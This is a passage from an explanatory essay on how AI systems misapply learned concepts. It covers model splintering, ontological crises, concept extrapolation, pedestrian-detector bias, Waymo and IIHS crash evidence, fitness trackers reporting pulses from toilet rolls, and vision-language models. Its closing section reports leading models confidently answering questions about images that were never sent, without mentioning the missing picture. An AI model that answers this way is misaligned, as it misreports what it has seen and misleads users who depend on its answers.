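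The lower blood pressure threshold shows how a revision affects test results for a whole group. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 300 have high blood pressure by both rules, 150 have it only by the 2017 rule, and 550 have it by neither. A program that follows the old rule perfectly flags only the first 300. The change lowers its sensitivity from 100% to 67% and its accuracy from 100% to 85%. If the program estimates the pressure itself and compares it with a limit, engineers only need to change the limit. If it outputs only "high" or "normal", they have to relabel the records and retrain it.

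Definitions can also differ between places at the same time. European cardiologists kept the limit of 140/90 in their 2018 guidelines, so a traveller with a reading of 134/78 had high blood pressure in Boston but not in Berlin. A company that sells the same wristband in both cities has to decide which definition its software should follow.

### Rules that depend on a learned category

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, also conclude that a rule such as "do not harm humans" protects only those whom the system recognises as human. If the system's category of "human" leaves out people in wheelchairs, the rule will not protect them, however careful its wording.

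*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day, and doctors generally adopted brain death as the definition. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. If doctors one day learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again.

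They call this breakdown model splintering, which Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, describes as moving from one imperfect model to another. In their account, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when some of those features appear without the others. "Person" might combine a human outline, body heat, movement and speech. On most streets these features occur together, so a program can rely on any of them. But a mannequin has only the outline, and an unconscious person lying under a blanket may have only the heat.

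Features that never vary in the training data are a particular problem. If an engineer trains a program to increase the number of smiling people, and every training picture shows a living person, nothing in the data indicates that being alive matters, so the program could score a roomful of smiling robots as highly as a roomful of smiling people.

This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, in which models that do equally well on the usual test behave differently elsewhere. With a mannequin, though, people know the right answer and only have to supply it. When surgeons first restarted stopped hearts, people had to decide what they wanted "death" to mean, and labeling more examples would not have settled that.

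An earlier version of the argument concerns software that replaces its whole picture of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent, which is anything that acts to achieve a goal. The agent describes the world using a set of states and objects, called its ontology, and its goal assigns a value to each state. Suppose programmers define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of moving atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

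His proposal is to translate the goal. For each state in the new description, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. It then calculates

value of a new state = sum over all old states of (probability of a match × value of the old state)

A search program finds the probabilities by adjusting two translations, one in each direction, until each description predicts the other's results as closely as possible. It compares their predictions of what happens after each action and of what the sensors would detect. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

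De Blanc tested this on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. This gave the fifth square a value of 1 and the others 0, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

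That goal was easy to translate because the agent could sense the end of the corridor under both descriptions. If the goal had been the old third square, the same probabilities would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, which may not be what the programmer wanted. A camera cannot sense personhood the way the agent could sense the end of the corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says the calculation becomes impractical for large ontologies.

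### Finding the possible meanings and asking which is right

Franklin and colleagues call their remedy concept extrapolation: extending a concept to a new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that software has to keep learning after release because the conditions in which people use it keep changing. One way to do this is for the software to look for several rules that fit its training examples, detect when those rules give different answers on a new input, and ask a person which rule to follow.

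*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes one such method, DivDis. It first uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting to learn several possible meanings of the original labels, then uses a few new labels to choose among them. DivDis performed substantially better than competing methods on data whose labels fit more than one meaning.

Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded in Oxford, built a test of the first stage from pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so a program can learn to read either the expression or the word. In some of the unlabelled pictures, the two conflict. The program has to use these pictures to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

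A program that read only the words and used them for both classifiers would get every word right and half of the expressions, averaging 75%. Only a higher score is evidence that a method has learned more than the words. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method when 10% of the unlabelled pictures contained a conflict. DivDis tends to work best when about half of them contain one, because the word then gives no clue to the expression. Conflicts are much rarer on real streets. If one picture in 1,000 contains a mannequin, that is 0.1%, a hundredth of the share in Aligned AI's test.

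One answer from a person can settle how to treat a whole class of inputs, which takes less work than labelling every odd picture. But the answer only helps if one of the candidate rules is right. Suppose a detector has found two rules for "person", a human outline and a human outline that moves. An engineer says that a mannequin is not a person, so the software is set to use the second rule and fails to detect a pedestrian standing still at the kerb.

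The company also tested its method on CoinRun, a simple video game. In the original version, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent trained on it usually learns to run right and often passes a coin placed elsewhere. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the company's program detected that the coin had moved, formed two hypotheses about its goal and tested which better fitted the new data. The program got the coin 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the best earlier software, which was only about 4% better than acting at random.

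These are the company's own figures, and the program still missed the coin in more than a quarter of its attempts. It also needed 50 examples with the coin in new places. Needing that many is harmless in a game, but a self-driving car must recognize wheelchair users as people before it has encountered 50 of them. Armstrong told Kahn that the company wanted to reduce the number until the software could choose the right goal the first time it received an unfamiliar input.

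Kahn's article presents the Tempe crash as an error of this type and claims that Uber's software had learned to recognise crosswalks instead of pedestrians. The NTSB's findings do not support this, because the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software also discarded an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label, and choosing between "crosswalk" and "pedestrian" would not have restored that history.

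A concept may also have more than one good extension to a new setting. Armstrong discussed this, and whether extrapolation is possible at all, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He was still looking for a method in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), which lists solutions to the three parts of the problem among the results he hopes a small research team will produce.

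### Most cases are clear

The examples so far are borderline, but most cases are clear. Elaine Herzberg was a person under every rule that a dataset has used. A mannequin has no kidneys, so no convention can make it a patient. Zhang and colleagues could ask annotators to separate "real persons" from "fake humans" without defining either term because everybody already knew the difference.

A labelling convention determines which word is attached to a box in an image and whether a test counts that box, but it doesn't affect who gets hurt. EuroCity Persons may label a wheelchair user a "rider", but a car that hits her does the same damage as it would if the label were "pedestrian". People can therefore criticise a labelling rule as bad for its purpose, which would make no sense if the rule alone determined what a person is.

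Health depends more on human decisions, because blood pressure and kidney function vary continuously and someone has to draw a line. Even so, under both the old and new rules, a patient with a reading of 190/120 has high blood pressure and one with 110/70 does not. In the example of 1,000 patients, 850 keep their label. The labels of the other 150 depend on a judgement about whether treating them does more good than harm, which new trials can give doctors a reason to revise.

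But software does not automatically learn what is clear to people. The CityPersons annotators knew that the mannequins were not people, but the ignore regions kept that knowledge out of the training. Engineers can correct this without a new definition of "person". They can label mannequins, posters and statues as "not a person", count seated people and wheelchair users when they score the detector, and test whether it has learned the difference. A new definition of kidney disease requires different work. A hospital has to record which definition each label followed and assign someone to update the program when doctors change the definition.

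## Has broader data made the detection of people dependable?

Many ordinary cars now brake automatically for pedestrians, and researchers can check on a test track whether they still do so when a person looks different from the usual examples. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester in this way. If the makers' training data were broad enough, changing the pedestrian's clothes should have made little difference.

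### Four outfits on a dark road

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru. Researchers drove each car at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like a road worker's. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit at 10 lux or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once.

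The table shows how much speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average. They used low beams except in the last column.

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes | Black clothes, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
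| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |

Neither car slowed for the strips, which help human drivers because their movement with the joints looks like somebody walking. David Kidd, who wrote the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors, but IIHS does not know why. The Honda slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20, so darkness alone can't explain the results.

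Putting a reflective jacket on a person is a small covariate shift, because the input changes but the correct label is still "person". In IIHS's standard test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Subaru had earned the top night-time rating of "superior" in that test, and the Honda had earned "advanced". Buyers could not tell from the Honda's rating that the car might fail to respond to a road worker.

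Kidd said in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* that the Subaru's performance shows "it can be done". The Subaru was on sale in 2023 and handled all four outfits almost perfectly, so the Honda's and Mazda's failures did not come from a limit on what cars could detect at the time. But the Subaru's success does not show that its maker had broader training data. Its system uses two side-by-side cameras, which can measure distance by comparing their views, while Honda and Mazda combine a camera with radar. Different sensors, different data or a different braking threshold could each explain the gap, and IIHS did not test these explanations separately.

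Honda and Mazda both said they would use the results to improve their systems. Supporters of broader data recommend this cycle of collecting failures and retraining, although here an outside laboratory had to find the failure. A test of three models can't show how many cars on the road share the weakness. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

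### Who goes undetected

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined differences between people rather than between their clothes. They ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street pictures from four collections. Two annotators labelled the clearly visible pedestrians by gender and as children or adults, and one collection already had skin-tone labels. A detector got credit for finding someone if the overlap between its box and the annotators' box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

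On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Every detector did worse on children in every collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. The detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people on average, a gap of only 0.44 percentage points.

These averages combine four general detectors, trained to find many kinds of object, with four designed for pedestrians. The table gives the average for each type separately.

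| Share of people missed | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detectors | 9.3% | 34.9% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Pedestrian detectors | 38.2% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

The skin-tone columns come from a single American collection, BDD100k. The pedestrian detectors missed more than half of the people in it, while the general detectors missed about one in twenty. The pedestrian detectors probably missed so many because they had trained on a narrower range of street scenes. This is good evidence that broader training improves detection, although the two types of detector also differ in design.

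The benefit was smaller for children, however. The general detectors missed about three-quarters fewer adults than the pedestrian detectors did, but only a third fewer children. One of the best, Faster R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because their small bodies fill fewer pixels. Undetected pedestrians of all ages also tended to have small bounding boxes. If size is the only reason, sharper cameras might help more than more training images of children. To find out, researchers would have to compare children with adults who are far enough away to appear equally small.

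Children are also rare in the pictures, with 591 labels against 19,524 for adults. Halving the number of children missed would therefore lower the miss rate for all pedestrians by only about 0.6 points, from 24.3% to 23.7%. A team that tracks only the overall rate could easily overlook such an improvement, or a decline.

Darkness made detection worse for everyone. The detectors missed 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. For children, the rates were 41.3% and 63.2%, though the night figure is based on only about 70 children. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women.

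An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. In the newer study, three of the four general detectors missed significantly more people with lighter skin, and no pedestrian detector had a significant gap.

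These miss rates don't measure the chance that a car hits someone, because the detectors analyzed single pictures, while a car records many pictures a second and may also have radar and lidar. All eight designs date from 2021 or earlier, but at least one, YOLOX, belongs to a family of models that the driving software Apollo uses, so the results are relevant to real vehicles.

### Rare movements and a blocked label

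Training a model on more examples of a group can even make it worse for a member who differs from the rest. In *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better* (2018), Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, describes testing models for automated vehicles on a simulated crossing with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All the models drove into her friend. The developers explained that the models had not yet learned enough about people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus retested them after further training, they drove into her friend again, with greater confidence.

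Treviranus assumes that the models had learned how most wheelchairs move and expected this one to go the other way. Her account is an anecdote without published test data, but arithmetic shows how this could happen. If n past cases all turned out the same way, one standard estimate of the chance that the next will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The estimate is 92% after ten wheelchairs that all moved forwards and 99.9% after 1,000, and only examples of people who move backwards would correct it.

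If Treviranus is right, the models may have recognised a wheelchair user but mispredicted her path, as Uber's software mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's. Counting how many wheelchair users a detector finds would not reveal that error.

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label. Wired found the block still in place in 2018, and in 2023 The New York Times reported that the app still could not identify pictures of gorillas. Google has since added a new AI search to the app, so the block may have changed.

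The block prevents the insult but does not show whether the underlying model has learned the difference. CLIP made the same kind of error despite its large and varied training set.

### Familiar animals in new places

Wildlife cameras allow a more controlled test of what happens when only the place changes. Each camera stays at one spot and takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested the classifiers on pictures taken at the same sites on other days, and on pictures from nine new sites in the region, where the mix of species was similar.

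| | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong species, whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Wrong species, picture cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |
| Average precision in locating animals, single pictures | 77% | 71% |
| Average precision in locating animals, short sequences | 85% | 84% |

Cropping away most of the background roughly halved errors at both familiar and new sites, but the classifiers still made more than twice as many errors at new sites. Because accuracy can improve at both without closing this gap, researchers measure effective robustness separately from accuracy.

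More pictures from the same sites helped little. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. A classifier needed about 500 examples of a species at known sites, and about 10,000 at new ones, to reach the same error rate. Spreading the training pictures over more than two sites, up to the ten available, also made little difference. Beery and colleagues expect the gap between known and new sites to narrow with far more than ten sites, so the experiment does not rule out the possibility that much broader data would work.

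The ability to locate animals carried over to new sites much better than the ability to name them. Average precision, shown in the last two rows of the table, combines the share of animals a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. When the detector could use its most confident result from a short sequence of pictures, it did almost as well at new sites as at old ones. This fits the engineers' argument that a machine can often respond to something in front of it without knowing what it is. But when Beery and colleagues set the threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the boxes were correct, and a car that braked for that many false boxes would be unusable.

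These results led Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) to propose a two-step method in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general detector finds animals in any location, and then a classifier that staff train on a smaller set of local pictures is applied. Conservationists now commonly use one such detector, MegaDetector, which labels animals, people and vehicles separately.

Identifying species in pictures from a new place is still a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed for this and tests it on pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania and from the American Southwest. The Serengeti pictures are crops that MegaDetector made with a confidence above 0.7, so they leave out every animal that MegaDetector missed or detected with lower confidence. Results on these pictures therefore can't show how often MegaDetector fails.

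The 2018 experiment also used no label for people. It shows how easily a category can become tied to a background, but it does not measure how often a camera in a new forest mistakes a hiker for a deer. Beery and colleagues do give one example that involves detecting both people and animals. A commercial recognition service correctly labeled a picture of cows on a beach "No Person" with 99% confidence but did not detect the cows.

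### The record of robotaxis

The best results for people come from whole vehicles on real streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) driven by the robotaxi company Waymo's cars with nobody behind the wheel. According to Human Progress's summary, the cars had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 82% fewer cyclist injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

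The advantage has held as Waymo's fleet has grown. Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over more than 220 million miles in five cities, up to March 2026. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures include those it did not cause.

These pedestrian figures come from Waymo's own data, but independent work supports the broader claim that its cars crash less. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that an IIHS study found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where differences in police reporting may have affected the comparison. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, according to TechSpot. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison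 of automated and human driving, also cites a study of insurance claims that found substantial reductions.

Raw crash counts are, by comparison, a poor measure of how well a car detects people. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, but it had also put more cars on the road. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, and such crashes provide almost no evidence about whether it can detect people.

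Waymo's injury record gives some support to the case for broader data, since its large fleet supplies many rare scenes for training. But we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from training data, because the cars also use lidar and radar, follow detailed maps and stay within approved areas. A car that slows down early can also avoid injuring someone it detects late.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. US traffic kills roughly one pedestrian per 450 million miles, so about 0.5 deaths would be expected in 220 million miles. In August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian, though the Los Angeles Times reports that it did not appear to be at fault. The 92% and 93% figures also combine all pedestrians. Because most of them are probably adults, the total could stay almost the same even if children or wheelchair users benefited much less.

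Tesla recently extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the service does not run later mainly because the cars might run over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

### A child who ran out from behind an SUV

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

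Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed and the braking, but it gives neither the moment of detection nor the speed at impact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's crash report to the federal regulator, which lists a speed of 6 mph, but that figure also comes from Waymo.

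If Waymo's account is right, the software recognised the girl, but the car didn't have enough room to stop. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. With the same braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The calculation is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate, but it suggests that driving slightly slower would have avoided the collision. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier.

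Waymo says, based on its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. With the same braking force, slowing from 17 to 14 mph would take only about 37% of the distance over which the Waymo car braked. At 7 m/s², that means the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. But the comparison assumes the same initial speed, and a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might already have been going slower.

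The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is looking at that possibility. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also mentions a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. No detector can find a child who is fully hidden behind an SUV, but software can learn that children are likely to appear in such a scene and slow down in advance. To learn this, it would need training data that covers schools and queues of parked cars as well as what children look like.

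Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the Santa Monica investigation without giving an outcome. The article is about a different problem, in which Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, but most of the incidents under review happened after it said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026.

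A car that stops and then drives on has probably detected something, so these incidents look more like poor decisions than failures to recognise a bus. It is unclear whether the software also detected the student. To find out, investigators would need the car's internal records, like those the NTSB used to reconstruct the Tempe crash.

Injury statistics leave out incidents in which nobody was hurt. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco residents reported close calls involving pedestrians, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Complaints can't establish how often close calls happen, and they rarely show whether the car detected the person late or detected them in time but drove too close. Arizona lawmakers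 proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it did not advance.

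## Can a system tell that no living person is there?

A car's software has to detect whether anyone is in the road, but many other systems assume that someone is there. A wristband calculates its wearer's pulse, a program that reads scans describes the patient in the picture, and an age check estimates the age of the face in front of the camera. If the wristband is wrapped around a toilet roll, or the picture never arrived, the system should report that there is nobody to measure.

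### How reflected light becomes a pulse

Most wristbands use photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures changes in blood volume with light. Small lamps on the back of the band shine green light into the skin, and a detector next to them measures how much comes back. Because blood absorbs green light, the amount that returns falls slightly each time a heartbeat pushes more blood into the vessels of the wrist, then rises again between beats.

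This ripple is small. Konopko, Janczak and Walendziuk (2025), in *Implementation of Vital Signs Detection Algorithm for Supervising the Evacuation of Individuals*, recorded it on a fingertip with a similar sensor that uses infrared light. With the lamp at its brightest, the signal averaged about 210,000 units and the pulse changed it by about 2,800, or 1.3%. On the wrist, the ripple was irregular, and with a dim lamp it was too weak to detect.

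The software therefore has to find a faint rhythm in a large and unsteady signal. It records the brightness many times a second and filters out changes that are too slow or too fast to be a pulse. Then it calculates how strongly the signal swings at each possible rate over several seconds, usually with a Fourier transform. It picks the strongest rate and multiplies it by 60, so 1.2 swings a second gives a pulse of 72 beats a minute.

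A sensor recording always has a strongest rate, even when it contains no pulse. An eight-second recording can separate rates 7.5 beats a minute apart, which leaves 19 candidates from 45 to 180. In random noise, all 19 are equally strong on average, but chance makes some stronger in any one recording, and the strongest is typically about 3.5 times the average. If the software accepts a rate only when it is at least three times as strong as the average, it still finds a "pulse" in about 62% of recordings of pure noise. Raising the threshold to ten times the average cuts that to less than 0.1%, but the software will then also reject many real pulses when the wearer moves or the band is loose.

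Filtering makes the problem worse. In *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*, Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026) observed that the signal from a wrist without a pulse often looks like random noise, and that a narrow filter can turn it into waves that resemble a pulse. If the filter keeps only frequencies in the range of human heart rates, any rate measured from the filtered signal will be plausible.

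Sometimes the sensor picks up a real rhythm from its surroundings. Steven LeBoeuf, who cofounded the sensor company Valencell, explained in Wareable's *Here's why heart rate monitors are getting bpm from bog rolls* that a sensor without blood flow to measure will pick up the closest thing to a signal, such as a flickering lamp or the vibration of an air conditioner. Even flicker much faster than a pulse can produce a plausible heart rate. Suppose a lamp flickers 100 times a second and the sensor takes 33 readings a second. The lamp goes through about 3.03 cycles between readings, so each reading catches it about 0.03 of a cycle later than the one before. After 33 readings, or one second, these shifts add up to one full cycle, and the software finds a steady rhythm of 60 beats a minute.

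### A toilet roll, a mug and a banana

In October 2018, users of the Chinese social network Weibo posted photographs of fitness trackers that showed a heart rate while strapped to toilet rolls. Reporters at the technology site Abacus bought one of the trackers, a Xiaomi Mi Band 3, to check. Shen reports in *Why is Xiaomi's fitness tracker detecting a heartbeat* that the band showed a heart rate for a toilet roll in only about a quarter of attempts, but showed one quickly and far more consistently for a mug and a banana. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 10152018* (2018) gives one figure for each object, and The Star's *Do toilet papers have a heartbeat?* (2018) lists readings that other users posted.

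| Object | Beats per minute | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet roll | 81 | Government Technology |
| Toilet roll, repeated attempts | 59 to 88 | Shen |
| Toilet roll, Apple Watch | 69 | The Star |
| Toilet roll, Apple Watch Series 4 | 29 to 176 | Wareable |
| Banana | 77 | Government Technology |
| Mug | 72 | Government Technology |
| Glass bottle | 88 | The Star |
| Can of soft drink | 97 | The Star |

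Apart from the extremes on the Apple Watch Series 4, these are ordinary resting heart rates for an adult, so no one could tell from the number alone that something was wrong. The mug and the banana gave readings of 72 and 77, which are slower than 81, contrary to Government Technology's suggestion that they gave faster readings because they reflect more light. Reflection alone can't explain a pulse either, because a surface that reflects a steady light sends back a steady signal. The variation has to come from noise, movement or other light. A shiny surface may explain why the band gave readings more consistently, since it returns about as much light as the software is designed to receive from skin.

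Jiangsu Television, a Chinese provincial broadcaster, tested four popular brands of fitness tracker on a person and on objects. According to CGTN's *Why could a fitness tracker detect heart rate* (2018), all four gave a pulse reading for the person, three gave one for a toilet roll, two for a stuffed toy and one for a plastic bottle. In another of the broadcaster's tests, four brands gave readings for a person that were very close to a hospital's. A device can therefore be accurate on people and still give a pulse reading for an object, and testing it only on people would not reveal this.

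Some watches did better. Wareable tried five on a toilet roll, and three, a Garmin Forerunner 935, a Fitbit Versa and a Samsung Galaxy Watch, gave no reading. The Samsung displayed a message to clean the sensor and attach the watch securely. The Apple Watch and a Fossil failed, showing heart rates of 60 and 89 beats a minute, along with a few prompts to tighten the band.

But one object is a narrow test. *Accuracy of Wrist-Worn Activity Monitors During Common Daily Physical Activities* reports that Garmin and Fitbit devices recorded heart rates while packed in a backpack on the way to work. Both did so again on a laboratory shaker that turned 22 times a minute. Movement probably supplied the variation that a toilet roll on a desk lacks.

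LeBoeuf thought this would matter once people use a wearable as a medical device, because then somebody has to know that the data come from a human "and not an inanimate object like a banana". He did not consider it a concern for fitness and running.

### An empty strap or a stopped heart

A watch that detects no pulse may be lying on a bedside table, or its wearer's heart may have stopped. Konopko and colleagues had to distinguish these cases for a wristband that helps rescuers evacuate nursing homes. They compared the sensor's signal in the open air, on artificial skin without a pulse, and on a finger.

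| Position of the sensor | Average brightness | Size of the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| In the open air, touching nothing | Up to 7,000 | 60 to 80 |
| On artificial skin without a pulse | Up to about 210,000 | About 300 |
| On a fingertip | Up to about 210,000 | 220 to 2,770, depending on the lamp |

Average brightness easily distinguishes a sensor in open air from one on skin, because skin reflects about 30 times as much light, but it can't distinguish artificial skin from a living finger. The size of the ripple in the reflected light can, but only when the lamp is bright. At the dimmest setting with a reported figure, the real pulse was smaller than the noise on the artificial skin, so the software must also check for a regular rhythm.

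A toilet roll or a mug would probably pass the brightness test, since both reflect light. The wristband also measures temperature, which should rule out most objects at room temperature, but perhaps not warm ones such as a mug of hot tea. Konopko and colleagues report that their classifier is nearly 95% accurate.

Movement is another clue, because a person's wrist is rarely as still as a table, even at rest. In an office test described in *Validation and optimisation of wearable accelerometer data pre-processing for digital measure implementation*, a program that used only movement correctly identified 84.8% of the time a device was off the wrist and 98.1% of the time it was on. When people were asleep, it wrongly classified the device as unworn for only 906 of about 1.8 million seconds. However, someone whose heart has stopped may lie completely still, so a program can't use stillness alone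 to distinguish that person's watch from one on a table.

Google's Pixel Watch 3 can call emergency services when it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three successive checks. First, the pulse signal must drop suddenly while the arm is still. A trained model then estimates the probability that a pulse was present and has disappeared. Finally, the watch switches on additional lights and detectors to look for a weak pulse that the first ones missed. If all three checks indicate a lost pulse, the watch vibrates, displays a message and then sounds an alarm. It calls only if the wearer doesn't respond. Because the first check requires a sudden loss of pulse, a watch that has been on a table for an hour should not start the sequence.

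Researchers can rarely record a heart as it stops, so Google's team collected data from patients whose doctors briefly stopped their hearts to test an implanted defibrillator. Cutting off the blood supply to a healthy volunteer's arm with a tight cuff produced a similar signal at the wrist, and the team used this safer method to gather most of its examples.

According to HospiMedica's *Smartwatch Algorithm Detects Cardiac Arrest*, the watch detected 67.23% of pulse losses in tests, so it missed about a third. In everyday use, it placed one unnecessary call in a combined 21.67 years of wear across all participants. At that rate, a million wearers would cause about 46,000 unnecessary calls a year. The rate is very uncertain, because one call is too few to rule out a true rate as high as one every four years of wear.

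A device can also make the opposite error and find no pulse in somebody who has one. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* describes three false alarms in sedated hospital patients, lasting 57 to 139 seconds. In two of them, the green signal had been fairly weak from the start. The red and infrared signals still showed a pulse during the false alarms, so a device that checked all three signals might have avoided them.

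Current watches measure the pulse of living people well. The review *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* reports average errors generally below 10% at rest or during steady exercise, and higher when the band fits badly, the wearer changes pace, or a tattoo or dark skin weakens the signal. Which?'s *Which smartwatch brands are most accurate for heart rate?* found errors at rest of 0.88% for Polar and 1.03% for Google's Pixel Watch range. As the Jiangsu test made clear, these figures can't show whether the same watches would report a pulse for a banana.

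### Scans that nobody sent

The X-ray classifiers described earlier cannot run without an image. Newer vision-language models answer questions in sentences, and the image is optional. If a user asks about an X-ray and the upload fails, the model can still write an answer from the question alone.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them without any pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. Every model produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of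 the time.

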